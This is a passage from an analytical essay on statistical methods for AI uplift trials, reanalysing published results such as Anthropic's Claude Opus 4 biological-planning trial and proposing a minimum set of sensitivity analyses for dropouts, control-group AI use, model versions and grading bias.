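The definition of an estimand has a more serious gap. The glossary lists the population, treatment, comparison, outcome and any conditioning variables, but leaves out the rule for intercurrent events that ICH requires. The paper's template for reporting a result has the same gap, so two teams could fill it in identically even though they estimated different effects. It has spaces for the people, the AI access, the effect, the comparison and the study period, but none for what the researchers did when participants stopped using the AI, controls started using it, or the developer replaced the model.

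Guideline 11 lets researchers exclude people who fail attention checks or performance thresholds, as long as they set the rule beforehand and report the results with and without the exclusions. Excluding people before randomisation is harmless. Excluding them afterwards, even under a rule set in advance, has the same weakness as a per-protocol analysis, because AI may affect who passes. For example, if AI makes a dull task easier to sit through, more of the weaker participants will pass the attention check in the AI group than in the control group, and AI will look less helpful than it is.

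### Should uplift studies test hypotheses at all?

In *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory*, Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues (2025) had ten employees of Los Alamos National Laboratory in the US, none with laboratory experience, attempt a three-day task. They randomly assigned five to use ChatGPT o1 and the internet, and five to use the internet alone. They concluded that formal hypothesis tests make no sense for such studies, because people vary too much in aptitude and motivation, and success is too hard to measure. They add that regulators and designers don't currently need a single yes-or-no answer. They would rather record in detail where people go wrong and how they use the AI.

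Their pilot used a version of ChatGPT that could see and speak, which kept telling people to press a red button on equipment that had no red button. A study with a handful of participants can find a problem like that, but a p-value would never reveal it. The transcripts that Rodriguez and colleagues studied were valuable for the same reason, because they helped explain a null result.

But a description also depends on assumptions, starting with what counts as success. The published results allow three definitions. The p-values below are new calculations using Fisher's exact test.

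| Definition of success | ChatGPT group (of 5) | Internet group (of 5) | Difference (points) | One-sided p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finished at the first attempt | 3 | 1 | 40 | 0.26 |
| Finished within two attempts | 4 | 3 | 20 | 0.50 |
| A final test confirmed the result | 3 | 2 | 20 | 0.50 |

Someone who reports that AI tripled the success rate has chosen the first row. The researchers also helped participants who got stuck, which would have hidden some of ChatGPT's benefit if the internet group received more help. Counting mistakes does not avoid the difficulty, because an observer who usually knows who has the AI must decide what counts as a mistake.

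Even their rule of thumb for sample size depends on a probability. They suggest making the treatment group about as large as 1 divided by the chance that an attacker would give up on the AI after a failure. For a determined attacker with a 1% chance of giving up, that means 100 people, which they think is enough to detect successes that happen about 1% of the time. But the chance of seeing at least one such success among 100 people is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 63%. A 95% chance would take 299 people.

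The claim that nobody needs a yes-or-no answer was also already wrong when they made it. Seven months earlier, Anthropic had used an uplift trial to help decide which safeguards a new model required. A developer making that decision will set a threshold somewhere, and it is better to choose the comparison beforehand than to pick it from a detailed description afterwards. A team can do that and also record how people worked.

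### Small trials near a decision threshold

AI developers have rarely run their own uplift trials. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* (2025) compared seven AI companies and credited only Anthropic with one, but it left out OpenAI's 2024 trial of GPT-4.

The system card for Claude Opus 4 (May 2025) describes a trial of how much Anthropic's models helped people write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. Groups of 8 to 10 participants had up to two days. The controls had only basic internet resources, because Anthropic wanted to compare its models with the most easily accessible alternative. The other groups also had Claude without its safeguards. Deloitte, a consultancy, scored the plans using a detailed rubric. The average score was 25% for the controls, 42% for people with Claude Sonnet 4, a smaller model, and 63% for people with Opus 4.

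Anthropic divided each score by the control score, which gave an uplift of 2.53 for Opus 4 and 1.70 for Sonnet 4. Its threat analysis had suggested that a ratio of up to 2.8 would keep the risk acceptable. A ratio of at least 5, or a raw uplift of at least 0.8 (presumably a difference of 80 percentage points), would add significant risk.

A ratio is sensitive to its denominator. The next table keeps the Opus 4 score at 63% and changes only the control score.

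| Control score | Ratio | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 12.6% | 5.0 | 50.4 |
| 20% | 3.2 | 43 |
| 22.5% | 2.8 | 40.5 |
| 25% (observed) | 2.5 | 38 |
| 30% | 2.1 | 33 |

In a control group of ten, one person scoring 25 points lower would have cut the average by 2.5 points and raised the ratio to 2.8. If one of the ten had secretly used an equally good chatbot and benefited fully, the 38-point difference would understate the effect of AI. Dividing it by the 90% difference in uptake gives 42.2 points, which implies a control score of 20.8% without AI and a ratio of 3.0.

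The trial could not have shown that Opus 4 had crossed the upper threshold, however capable the model was. Controls scored 25%, so even a perfect score would have given a ratio of only 4 and a difference of 75 percentage points.

Anthropic attached a margin of ±13 points to the control and Opus 4 scores and ±11 to the Sonnet 4 score, but its account of the trial does not define them. They could be standard deviations, standard errors or 95% intervals. With nine people in each group, the usual approximation gives very different intervals for the ratios:

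| Meaning of the ± figures | 95% interval for Opus 4 | 95% interval for Sonnet 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Standard deviation of people's scores | 1.8 to 3.6 | 1.2 to 2.5 |
| 95% interval for the average | 1.4 to 4.4 | 0.9 to 3.0 |
| Standard error of the average | 0.8 to 7.6 | 0.5 to 5.3 |

All of these intervals are somewhat too narrow, because the approximation works poorly in such small groups. Anthropic concluded that it could not rule out a dangerous level of uplift for Opus 4 and released the model with stricter safeguards. That decision is sound whether or not the figures are standard deviations, because every interval for Opus 4 extends past 2.8. The conclusion that Sonnet 4 was below the threshold follows from this trial only if they are standard deviations. Anthropic had other evidence, including tests by Deloitte's biosecurity experts, who found Sonnet 4 clearly weaker than Opus 4.

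The Sonnet 4 group used an early version of the model that Anthropic thought was probably less capable than the final one. For the ratio to reach 2.8, the group's average would have had to rise from 42% to 70%, which is higher than the Opus 4 score. Using the early version is therefore unlikely to have changed the conclusion by itself.

Later results are hard to compare with these. *Section 2*, an online summary of the system card for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, gives average scores in a virology trial that range from 0.27 for the controls to 0.68 in a condition labelled agentic Mythos Preview. The ratio is 2.5, the same as for Opus 4. But a ratio depends on the task, the rubric and what the controls could do, so equal ratios don't show that the two models helped equally. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review, warns against directly comparing uplift estimates from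 written, computer-based and laboratory studies.

The choice of control can also change what a trial measures. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (November 2026) describes a trial in which ten people used Beam and ten used a rival model, Kimi K3. The difference was not statistically significant, and one participant was a marked outlier. A trial with ten people in each group has an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about 1.3 standard deviations, and a lower chance of detecting a smaller one. Even a precise estimate of zero difference would show only that Beam helped no more than Kimi K3, and both might help a great deal. The comparison suits a company asking whether its release adds to the existing risk, but it doesn't measure how much AI helps compared with having none.

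Gupta and colleagues ran a much larger trial, with 527 participants, and fixed their decision rule in advance. To count as material uplift, an increase had to be significant at the 5% level after a Bonferroni correction and at least 10% of the scale's range. It had to meet both criteria when people wrote a plan from scratch and when they revised an existing one. Blinded experts graded the plans. The researchers found material uplift in one of four fields, added safeguards and retested the model. Uplift then stayed below the thresholds.

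Their rule leaves two assumptions to test. To measure revision, they compared plans that people wrote without AI on the first day with the same people's AI-assisted revisions on the second. No group revised without AI, so the comparison assumes that a second day of work alone would have added nothing. If scores rose by 1.5 points on a scale from 0 to 10, and a second day without AI would have added half a point, AI's contribution would be 1 point, the minimum the rule requires. The rule also compares the estimate with the threshold and ignores the upper end of its interval, so an increase of 0.9 points would fall short even if the interval ran from 0.4 to 1.4. A developer that wants to rule out a 1-point effect should check that the whole interval lies below 1.

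### When the researchers are also the participants

Small trials can give clear answers when the effect is large. *Life After Benchmark Saturation* (Nadgir, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) measured how much time an AI agent saves people who are rerunning the code behind published papers to check the results. Five of the study's own researchers made 50 attempts at results from 20 papers, half with an agent and half without, assigned at random. Work without AI took 2.11 times as long as work with it. The published standard error implies an interval of roughly 1.6 to 2.7, if the model used the logarithm of time.

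One assumption to check concerns the three-hour limit, which cut off 5 of the 25 attempts without AI and none of those with it. If each of those five would have taken six hours, the ratio would rise from 2.11 to about 2.11 × 2^(5/25) = 2.4. Longer times would raise it further, so the limit cannot have created the effect.

The participants also knew what the study was about and may have expected AI to help. If this made them spend 25% longer on manual work, the true ratio would be 2.11/1.25 = 1.7. To explain the whole effect, they would have had to take more than twice as long as necessary on manual work, which is hard to believe of people who were trying to finish. The speedup is therefore fairly secure for these five people. But the researchers had no verified answers, so a quick wrong attempt counted the same as a quick correct one, and no reanalysis can fix this.

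### A minimum set of analyses

A team has to state its estimand and the conclusion it is testing before it chooses sensitivity analyses. In a safety trial, the conclusion is often that uplift is below some threshold. The tipping point is then the smallest departure from an assumption needed to push the upper end of the confidence interval above that threshold, and whether p stays below 0.05 may not matter.

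The following set draws on clinical guidance, mainly from ICH, the National Research Council and Morris and colleagues. It is not an adopted standard, and the ranges are only starting points.

| Assumption | Main analysis | Sensitivity analysis | Range to try | What to report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People with missing results would have done as well as similar people who finished | Uses the recorded data to allow for missing results | Change the assumed results, separately in each group | Odds of success from a quarter to four times those of similar finishers | Number missing and reasons, by group; the combinations that change the conclusion |
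| No controls used AI | Keeps everyone in their assigned group | Divide the effect by the assumed difference in uptake | From the share of controls who admit using AI up to a third, or more if records suggest it | Evidence of AI use; the share that changes the conclusion |
| The AI worked equally well throughout | Combines results from all versions | Assume that the newer version helped more | From no improvement to the largest gain seen in other tests of the two versions | Versions, settings and dates; the gain that changes the conclusion |
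| Graders made the same errors in both groups | Uses blinded scores | Assume different error rates in each group, or use a second grader's scores | Error rates from expert regrading, including their margins of error | Agreement between graders; how often they guessed the group; the favouritism that changes the conclusion |
| Knowing their group did not affect people's performance | Makes no adjustment | Subtract an assumed direct effect of assignment | A few points in each direction, guided by records of effort and time | The direct effect that changes the conclusion |
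| The statistical model is adequate | Uses one model named in advance | Use another reasonable model, such as a different way to allow for repeated tasks | The alternatives named in the plan | The estimate and interval from each model |

The second and fifth rows apply when the estimand is the effect of using AI compared with having no AI. Under a treatment policy estimand, their adjustments would be supplementary analyses. The upper figure of a third in the second row comes from Magill and colleagues' review of mental health trials.

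The third row needs a formula. Suppose a share *w* of the AI group used the newer version, and it helped by *g* points more than the older one. If the two sets of people were alike, then

effect of the newer version = observed effect + (1 − *w*) × *g*.

Suppose the observed effect is 10 points and 30% of the AI group had the newer version (*w* = 0.3). The newer version's estimated effect is then 10 + 0.7 × *g*, where *g* is the number of points it adds over the older version. If the developer's threshold is 15 points, the estimate reaches it when *g* is about 7.1. The developer can then ask whether the newer version's advantage in other tests makes a gain of that size plausible. In the laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues, everyone in the AI group gained access to GPT-5 partway through, so *w* would have to be the share of the work done with GPT-5, which is harder to define.

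A team should also report each result as both a ratio and a difference, with an interval for each, and give the control group's score. Anyone could then repeat the calculations for Opus 4 above. The team should say how many people declined to take part or withheld tasks, because no reanalysis can recover work that never entered the trial, as METR found.

The ranges should cover errors in both directions, since an assumption that is cautious in a drug trial may cause an uplift trial to miss a danger. Teams will need to adjust the ranges for each trial. Four times the odds of success is generous for people who gave up on a hard laboratory task, but it may be too low for programmers who left because they refused to work without AI.

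### Cost and confidential data

Most of these calculations take a statistician no more than a few days once the data exist. The expense is in collecting the right data. A trial has to budget from the start for logging AI use, asking participants why they dropped out and having experts regrade a sample, but these cost little compared with a $1.9 million trial like the novice study.

A requirement for larger samples would be much harder to meet. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* recommends in Guideline 9 that researchers without earlier results plan for an effect of 0.3 to 0.4 standard deviations and a significance threshold of 0.005. To have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of that size, a trial needs about 330 to 590 people, which is three to five times the median in the studies that Paskov and colleagues discussed. Testing whether AI helps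 some kinds of people more than others takes about four times as many people.

The paper acknowledges that some teams will struggle to meet its demands, but it cautions against adopting only part of the framework because strength in one area can't make up for a gap in another. It favours making compliance easier through templates and training. The argument against partial adoption is weaker for sensitivity analyses. A team that can't afford 590 participants can still calculate how many dropouts would change its result, and that calculation is at least as important for a small trial as for a large one.

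Romero-Severson and colleagues point out that nobody can run a laboratory trial for every new model. They recommend a few large trials, perhaps run by a consortium. Researchers could then use the results to build cheaper tests of the steps where AI helped most. A consortium would also be well placed to agree on a common set of analyses, since its members would have to settle on one protocol anyway.

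Confidentiality is a harder obstacle. Under Guideline 22, researchers should put anonymised data, code and materials in a public archive. In a trial about weapons, the materials may be dangerous to release, and the answers even more dangerous. Anthropic does not publish some of its thresholds and results, although it shares its full assessment with outside partners. Three of the 16 studies in the practitioner interviews will probably never be published, for commercial or security reasons.

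*STREAM (ChemBio)* proposes a compromise for benchmark tests that would also work for trials. The developer leaves sensitive details out of its public report and gives them to an independent body, such as a government AI safety institute, which publishes a statement about what it saw. For an uplift trial, the body could rerun the minimum set on the full data and name the assumptions that changed the conclusion, without revealing the tasks or the rubric.

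Much of the set needs no such arrangement. It would not help anyone build a weapon to know how many people were in each group, how many dropped out, how many people in the control group used AI, or which version of the model people had. Anthropic could define its ± figures in one sentence, and readers would then know whether its trial had ruled out an uplift as large as the threshold for Sonnet 4.
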